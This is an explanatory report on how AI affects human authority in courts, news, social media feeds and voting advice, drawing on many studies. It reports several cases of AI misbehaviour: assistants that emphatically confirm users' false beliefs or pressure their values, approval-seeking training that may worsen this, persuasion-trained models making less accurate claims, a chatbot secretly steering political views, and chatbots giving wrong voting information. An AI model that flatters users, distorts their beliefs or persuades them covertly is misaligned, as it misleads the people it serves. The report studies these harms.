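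Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the scores' influence by comparing people just either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison. Their scores were nearly the same, so any large difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

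Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more often and so score higher, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In simulations where judges always followed the recommendations, it rose by 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that always following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall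 but lengthened sentences for the young.

The judges were not trying to correct the score's predictions, so how often they caught its errors does not measure whether they were right. They had a different aim, which is a clearer sign of authority than catching errors. Their discretion also did harm. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

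A risk score can even give judges more freedom. Virginia's scores for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet fewer of these offenders went to prison after the state introduced the scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically. A judge will face more criticism for releasing someone who reoffends than for imprisoning someone harmless, and can cite a low score to defend the release.

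### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a pretrial risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the test as the first randomised field trial of its kind. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, the score uses a person's age and eight factors from their criminal history. Staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the judge saw the score, so the assignment was close to random. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation that came with the score.

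The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases someone without a deposit. Researchers could see which people offended after a signature bond, but not whether people given cash bail would have offended if they had been given a signature bond instead. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the random assignment to work around this problem.

Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without the score. They set cash bail in 250, and 150 of the people released on a signature bond commit an offence. In another 1,000 cases, judges see the score, set cash bail in 260, and 145 of the people released on a signature bond offend. Because the assignment was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would offend on a signature bond. Five fewer people did so when judges saw the score, so judges must have set cash bail for five more of the people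 who would have offended. Judges set cash bail ten more times in total, so the other five were people who would not have offended. In this example, the score led to five more correct decisions and five more mistakes.

In the real trial, the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' bail decisions, and automatically following its recommendations would have produced worse decisions than the judges made. The same research programme has since run a trial in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone.

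Overall, these studies are evidence against the idea that people gradually stop questioning the machines that advise them. In Virginia and Kentucky, judges used the scores less over time. But a risk score saves a judge little work, because the judge still has to hold the hearing and explain the decision. Judges have more reason to rely on a program that writes the explanation, because it saves them that work.

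### Invented cases in filings and rulings

Courts increasingly receive filings that cite cases invented by AI, and judges have punished some of the people responsible, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Judges' offices have made similar mistakes. In 2025 two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later told a senator that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) recounts a March 2026 *La Presse* report that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a ruling that cited invented cases.

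The errors in AI-drafted rulings that make the news are probably the easiest to catch, because anyone can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist. Omissions are harder to notice, as they are in AI-drafted regulations, and so is too much weight on one witness.

Nobody knows how many rulings AI has helped to write. Analysts have made informal estimates for American federal opinions, but *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) points out that programs that detect AI writing can fail on paraphrased or translated text and may wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others.

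Rules for AI in court have been slow to follow. In South Africa, where one judge used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments, the judiciary was still finalising its AI policy in October 2026 (Mawson, 2026, *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*). American judicial officials are close to shelving a prominent attempt to write rules on AI, partly because they cannot agree on how to define AI (Law360, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*).

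### What the human must still do

Quebec's courts responded to the invented cases with joint guidelines that keep AI out of the decision. Judges may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess whether a witness is believable, reason about the law, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. Lee notes that Quebec's judges have no approved, secure tool, so any they use would be a commercial product on someone else's servers. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes that courts test advanced models in a secure system of their own.

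In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. The system assesses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator must review the draft, can change it, and issues the final award.

China's courts also use AI to help with cases and documents. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told them that AI must not decide cases in place of a judge, that judges may use its output only for reference, and that judges remain responsible for their rulings.

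All three arrangements leave the formal decision to a person, but that person does the work at different stages. A Quebec judge has to reach a view before using AI on the text. The arbitrator might form a view only after reading a complete and persuasive draft, which makes automation bias a greater danger.

### Comparing a language model with human judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. A general was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes, and the legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Each judge received a precedent that either supported or undermined the conviction, and a description of the general as either remorseful and committed to reconciliation or mocking the tribunal.

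The judges ruled more favourably for the sympathetic general and gave the precedent no clear weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and was largely unaffected by sympathy, as were law students in an earlier study. When the precedent supported the conviction and the general was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges did.

Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges take sympathy into account, but it treated the general's good deeds as irrelevant. When they asked it to act as a legal realist, a judge who weighs justice and consequences as well as rules, it upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons. Sympathy affected its answers only when they asked it to assess the ruling as a scholar. It then agreed with the conviction more often when the general was sympathetic, the opposite of what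 the judges had done.

War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran repeated the comparison with a car accident case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). A court had found that the injured passenger deserved $750,000 for pain and other non-economic harm. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions the judge sat in Wyoming, where a strict rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In others the judge sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran treated as the state where both people lived.

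The 61 federal judges followed the law in 52% of cases. GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Based on the rates for each version of the case, two judges given identical papers would have disagreed about 30% of the time, though only a handful of judges saw each version.

Much of the judges' apparent error may have been deliberate. Only 31% applied the cap, although the law required it for 46% of them, and they avoided it more often under South Dakota's loose standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. They also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. If it has more than one, some of the "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, before the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019.

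### Cheaper justice and less discretion

AI could help people who cannot afford a lawyer, some of whom might otherwise give up their claims. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. AI use is hard to prove, so the finding is uncertain, as the full title of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reflects.

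More lawsuits also mean more work for judges. If the number of cases rose by a third and nobody appointed more judges, a judge with four hours for each case would have three. Courts might then turn to AI drafts to clear the backlog, much as the imaginary permit office did. Alan Albright, a federal judge in Texas, is more hopeful. He argues in *Judges On AI* that AI help with administrative work and organising material would leave judges more time for the issues the parties dispute.

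Whether judges lose authority to AI will depend partly on what they stop reading. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, the trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, or roughly eleven hours of reading at 250 words a minute. They were too long for GPT-4o, so Posner and Saran had it summarise them first, and they acknowledge that the summaries could have lost important nuances. A judge who reads only such a summary relies on the model to select which facts matter.

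Consistency benefits people whose case would otherwise depend on which judge they got. But a model can also make the same mistake every time. GPT-4.1, an older model, applied the law of the state where both people lived in every run of the car accident case, which was correct in South Dakota but wrong in every Wyoming case. Human judges who make different mistakes can correct each other on appeal, but an appeals court that relied on the same model might repeat the error.

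Discretion also lets judges respond to cases that lawmakers did not foresee. Posner and Saran suggest that strict rule-following by AI could endanger the rule of law, because judges' departures from formal rules may help the law develop and keep public support. They also doubt that voters would accept judges they could not influence through appointments. But judges' departures in Virginia included the racial disparities, so reducing their discretion would sometimes make sentences fairer. A model that always applied the rules would also remove the leniency for young people.

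### Whether a signature protects authority

| Test | Risk scores | AI-drafted rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to divert people from prison. | A judge or arbitrator can change a draft, but a signature does not show whether they considered doing so. |
| Time | Judges can read a score in seconds and still hear the case. | Reviewing a draft properly may require reading the whole record, which removes much of the time saved. |
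| Options | Judges see the defendant's file as well as the score. | The model influences which facts and precedents the judge considers. |
| Appeal | Loomis could appeal to human judges but could not examine the formula. | A higher court can reverse the ruling, though it may miss the error if it uses the same model. |
| Return | Judges can sentence people without scores, and relied on them less over time. | Judges can still write rulings themselves, as long as they and their clerks keep the skill. |
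| Response | Judges kept their leniency towards young people. | GPT-4o followed a change in precedent, but not a request to weigh justice as well as rules. |

Judges have kept their authority over risk scores. Whether they keep it over AI-drafted rulings depends largely on what the required signature means. Because a judge must sign, the losing side has someone to hold responsible, and the judge has the right to refuse a draft. But the two American judges' names were on the orders they had to withdraw, so a signature cannot prove that anyone checked the text.

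Requiring judges to give written reasons would help less than one might expect. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy affected the judges' rulings, but none of them mentioned it in their reasons. Judges could also leave out how much an AI draft influenced them, and a model can now write convincing reasons for whichever result it proposes.

A judge's signature is a stronger safeguard when the judge has to reach a decision before seeing the AI's. Quebec's guidelines take this approach, which gives up most of the time that AI could save. An arbitration service could get some of the same protection by having its arbitrators decide a random sample of cases before they see the AI's draft. If they often disagreed with the draft in those cases but hardly ever changed it in the others, they would mostly be signing the model's decisions.

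## News written, ranked and summarised by AI

A reporter's byline, like a judge's signature, shows whom to hold responsible but doesn't prove who wrote the text. News editors now share with software the decisions about what to write, which story to put first, and how to sum it up.

Suppose a council plans to close a swimming pool. The local paper may have AI draft the article from the council's press release. A social media feed then ranks the article against everything else residents could see that day, and some residents read only a chatbot's three-sentence summary. Even if people still control what the paper writes, they could lose control of what reaches its readers.

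### How much text AI now writes

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement for newspapers in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing.

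False alarms can explain very little of this. The researchers also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had yet had access to ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 190 of the newspaper articles, but it flagged about 17,000. In a sample, a rival detector agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels, so there is more doubt about the articles it flagged. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes Pangram.

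Pangram flagged AI text in 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports were especially likely to contain AI text, and articles about crime and war were less likely to. Advance Publications, a large newspaper owner, used AI in 81% of its weather reports and discloses this. Having AI write the forecast is ordinary automation if the editor tells readers and can give the work back to people.

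Of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed that AI had helped to write them, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI.

Russell and colleagues then checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one false or invented claim, such as a fabricated quotation, in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. Many errors therefore got past whatever checks the newspapers made, but nobody knows how many others editors removed, so their catch rate is unknown. Small newspapers may also have fewer people to check facts, which would cause more errors with or without AI.

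In large newspapers, AI text appears mainly in pieces by guest writers. In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged AI use in about 4.5% of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Politicians, executives and scientists used AI most, while veteran columnists hardly used it.

The share is larger on the web as a whole. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that by the end of that period, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. Since early 2025 the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

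They corrected these figures for detectors' mistakes. In its simplest form, the correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 14% of pages, catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, the true share of AI pages is (14 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 12%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated the rate of false alarms partly from pages published before 2022, which should contain almost no AI text.

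AI text accounts for a quarter of web pages but probably much less of what people read. It was most common, at 27.5%, on the sites that other sites link to least, such as those of a dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant. On the most central sites, which include Wikimedia and the *Financial Times*, its share was 11.6%.

### How a feed decides what comes first

Social media feeds mostly rank posts by predictions of how each user will react. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction to each post, including whether the user would repost it, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

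A simple feed might rank posts by multiplying the chance of each reaction by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A resident has a 10% chance of liking the local paper's article about the pool and a 1% chance of replying, so the article scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The resident has a 4% chance of liking a post that calls the councillors crooks and a 5% chance of replying, so that post scores 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54 and appears above the article. The post would get the same score if the reply were a complaint about it.

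Milli and colleagues tested whether people want the posts that Twitter's algorithm chooses for them. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked the users about every post. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and hostility towards the other political side than the latest posts did. Users liked the algorithm's posts slightly better overall, but they liked its political posts less than the political posts in the chronological list.

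### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Two large experiments on Meta's platforms during the 2020 American election found that changing people's feeds had little effect on their views. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

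In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for some users. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the sample was large enough to rule out anything but small effects.

Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users in the summer of 2024 who installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After a week with far fewer of these posts, people rated the other party's supporters about two degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale.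 After a week with more of them, ratings were about two and a half degrees colder. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) may explain why the Meta studies found so little. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Among people who already had the algorithm, switching it off had no measurable effect.

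The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. The Meta experiments also took an algorithm away from people who had already used it, so they could have missed an effect that had already happened. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond to one. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but not for personality.

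The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different changes. The Meta experiments and Gauthier and colleagues did not find that switching between whole feeds changed how people felt about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues found that changing how much people saw of one particular kind of post did affect those feelings. Switching to a chronological feed is much less targeted. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones.

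### Effects on a whole society

All these experiments compared individuals in a society where nearly everyone else's feed stayed the same, so they could not measure how feeds change what newspapers and politicians write.

Suppose readers' anger about politics stood at 3 on a ten-point scale before social media feeds ranked posts by reactions. Newspapers then learned that angry headlines reach more people and wrote more of them, and everyone's anger rose to 5. If researchers give one reader a chronological feed, she still sees angry headlines from the papers she follows, and her anger falls only to 4.9. The experiment measures an effect of 0.1, although ranking by reactions has added 2. But the result would be the same if headlines had never changed and anger had risen for an unrelated reason, so the experiment can neither establish nor rule out the larger effect.

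In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated Italian political debate on Twitter, using a model fitted to the debate from 2018 to 2022. The model treats which posts people see separately from how they react to them. When everyone in the simulation received a chronological feed, people spread their attention over more sources and audiences became less divided into separate camps. Simulated misinformation warnings and prompts to think about accuracy left those divisions almost unchanged.

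The simulation captures changes across a whole network that no survey of individuals could show. But it treats the posts of politicians and newsrooms as fixed, so it leaves out how they might adapt to a different feed. A platform could test whether they adapt by changing the feed for every user in some regions, including local newsrooms, for a year or more while leaving it unchanged in others.

### Summaries of the news

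A feed shows people the original article or post, but an AI assistant can replace it with a summary. The assistant has to select what to leave out, even if it never tries to persuade anyone.

The BBC led a test of AI assistants' answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

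The assessors worked for news organisations, which compete with the assistants and so have reason to grade them strictly. They did not grade human summaries for comparison. The assistants had improved somewhat since a BBC test published in February 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones in both tests.

Tests from 2026 are more mixed. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots and search engines about falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, found that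 chatbots still pass on material from sanctioned Russian state media. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could make conspiracy theories seem legitimate. If assistants now make fewer factual errors, the remaining problems will be harder to count, because people can disagree about which context a story needs.

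Few readers check AI answers against their sources. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. The audience for news from AI assistants is still fairly small. The Reuters Institute's yearly survey found that 7% of people used them for news in 2025 and 10% in 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

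AI assistants depend on reporters to find things out, which gives reporters some implicit control. An assistant can summarise a council meeting only if somebody attended it or the council published a record. But if readers stop visiting a newspaper's site, the newspaper loses the income that pays its reporters, and assistants may then use worse material instead. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four AI search engines sometimes cited AI-generated pages when asked 712 questions about politics, health and the environment.

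### Whether culture needs human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence on people has kept both culture and the economy from becoming too harmful. They treat ideas, habits and beliefs as competing to spread, much as genes do. Until now, all of these have needed human carriers. A useful idea, such as a good way to store grain, tends to spread because the people who hold it do well. A harmful one can also spread, but there is a limit to the damage it can do, because a belief that persuaded a whole community to stop growing food would disappear along with the community.

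If AI can write, pass on and select ideas without people, harmful ideas could survive the ruin of the people who believed them. AI could also produce and test new versions of an idea far faster than societies learn to resist them.

The limit never gave much protection. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that destructive ideologies have often flourished, and a community's failure comes too late to help its members. Losing the limit would therefore matter most in extreme cases and over long periods, which none of the experiments on feeds can test.

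An early example shows how much AI culture still depends on people. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes presented itself as Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile character. Because people found Sydney interesting, users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

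Social media feeds only partly fit the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues. Feeds select posts by human reactions, so an idea that nobody reacts to will not spread far. But Twitter users reacted to political posts that they said they would rather not see, so people can spread an idea without endorsing it. AI search engines that cite AI-written pages fit the argument better, because software can write, select and summarise a page before anyone reads it. A person still asks the question, though, and can reject the answer.

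Critics of the hypothesis reply that audiences will still choose what they read and watch, and that content that supports human interests can compete. People have limited time for media, so even 1% of the funding might pay for enough good AI-made articles and films to fill it, and people might prefer these to material that worked against them.

Some evidence supports this reply. The largest newspapers and most central websites contain the least AI text, perhaps because they have a reputation to lose. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, argues from a survey that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news organisations they cite, which gives AI companies a reason to keep using professional reporting.

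But that reply holds only if people can find this content and recognise it, and if their preferences stay their own. X's algorithm showed users 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Only seven in 200 AI-written articles disclosed AI use, so readers could not avoid them. After a few weeks with X's algorithm, people chose to follow different accounts, so the feed had changed the preferences that were supposed to constrain it. Newspapers and friends also change people's preferences, but a newspaper cannot adjust to each reader's reactions.

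### Readers choose from what software shows them

| Test | Writing | Ranking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Editors can reject a draft, but many AI errors reach print. | Users can hide posts, and companies can change the formula. | Readers can check the sources, but few say they do. |
| Time | Editors can hold a story until someone has checked it. | Nobody reviews each feed, but engineers can test the formula beforehand. | Nobody checks an answer before the reader sees it. |
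| Options | Editors choose what to publish. | Software chooses which posts come first. | Software chooses the sources and what to leave out. |
| Appeal | Readers can ask the paper for a correction. | A "show less" button reaches software, not a person. | Newsrooms can complain, but cannot see most of the answers. |
| Return | Large papers still write nearly all their news without AI. | People can switch feeds, but keep the accounts they followed. | People can visit news sites, if those sites can still pay reporters. |
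| Response | Readers can change papers, but seldom know which articles AI wrote. | Twitter's users got political posts they liked less. | Answers improved between the BBC's tests, perhaps for other reasons. |

The Options test gives the clearest cause for concern. Editors have always left stories out, but everyone in town could see the same front page, and a rival paper could print the missing stories. Feeds and chatbot answers differ from person to person and are mostly private, so a resident who never hears about the pool has no easy way to learn that others did.

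European law requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. That option helps people who look for it, but whoever sets the default decides what most people see. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76% of the X users had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

Companies have kept more authority than their users to change how these systems behave. X's owner can change what the algorithm promotes, and an AI company can change which sources its assistant prefers. Users mostly influence a feed through their reactions, and the software may count even angry reactions as approval.

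Platforms could ask people what they want to see and rank posts by their answers. When Milli and colleagues simulated this, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it showed fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A feed that better matched what its users say they want could therefore leave them knowing less about the people they disagree with.

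## Voters and lawmakers who take advice from chatbots

Feeds and news summaries affect what people know before they decide. People also ask chatbots for help with the decision itself, including how to vote, and have chatbots write to officials for them. People still cast every vote and can ignore the advice. But a vote gives them control only if it expresses what they want, and advice can change what they believe, value and do.

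### Beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead them to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. The paper calls this reality distortion. In value judgement distortion, the person knows the facts, but the assistant pressures them into putting economic needs above the forest. In action distortion, the person knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but is short of time and asks the assistant to write a public comment, which fails to reflect their view.

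In all three cases, the planning office receives a valid comment from a real resident and cannot tell that anything went wrong.

Under this definition, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. A sailor who uses satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but can still go where they want. Forgetting how to look up a polling station matters much less for a voter than losing the ability to tell whether a candidate's promise makes sense. The Return test is stricter because its result also depends on what the sailor would do if the satellites failed.

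### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues looked for these distortions in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated each one from "none" to "severe".

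About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion, such as confirming a delusion. Severe potential for each of the other two distortions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion was more common in conversations on relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those on society and culture (about 5%) or software (less than 1%).

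Users asked the assistant to confirm a belief they already held, it agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. This happened more often than the assistant inventing a falsehood, which it seldom did. A voter who already suspects a candidate of corruption could become more certain without learning anything.

Older data suggest the problem grew. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was lower when people showed signs of having acted against their own values, often regret over sending a message the AI had written. But it stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. A company that trained its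 assistant mainly to win approval could therefore make the distortion worse.

The study mostly measured potential for harm. It found signs that reality distortion had occurred in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice was bad. The data cover only one company's assistant, and the people who rate conversations may have changed. For example, if newer models made fewer basic mistakes, users would complain about them less often, and personal conversations would make up more of the ratings.

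The severe rates are also less certain than they look. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for most of the 0.076%.

### What voters asked in 2026

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Only 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for.

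Chat records also suggest that users rarely ask chatbots how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and roughly one in fifty of those, or about 0.01% of the total, asked whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that users mostly got information rather than recommendations.

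By Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters tend to know little about judicial candidates, so they have less to check the advice against.

A Los Angeles voter, whose story appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city councillor, Nithya Raman. The voter had set the aim herself, so this was not value judgement distortion, but the choice between Bass and Raman depended on a forecast she could not easily check. Both women advanced and the Republican lost.

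Chatbots often got simpler questions wrong. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services using questions from popular Google searches. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

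McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. In NPR's own test, four of the five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

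If a chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline, they can lose their chance to vote, but this kind of error is the easiest to find and fix because election offices publish the correct dates. Advice about which judge a person should prefer is harder to check because there is no published right answer.

### How far chatbots can persuade people

In the largest set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 people. Their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reports that training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting the models to use more information, and where they increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

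AI can also persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk with a model for about seven minutes. Talking about a real petition raised the share of people who signed it by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with talking about a neutral topic. The kinds of conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Those supporters may already have wanted to sign, so a large effect on behaviour does not by itself show that AI made anyone act against their values.

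Skilled human persuaders may not be able to compete with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part in a conversation that the researchers designed to persuade them. A company trying to influence its users secretly would have to wait for a suitable moment. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. With some voters, it argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

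The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while the hidden persuasion shifted it by one point, too little to distinguish from zero.

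Part of the reason is that suitable moments were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those who did receive an argument by dividing the average effect by the share of people whom the hidden instruction exposed to one:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

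This effect is only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark persuades people less than a sustained argument. People also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

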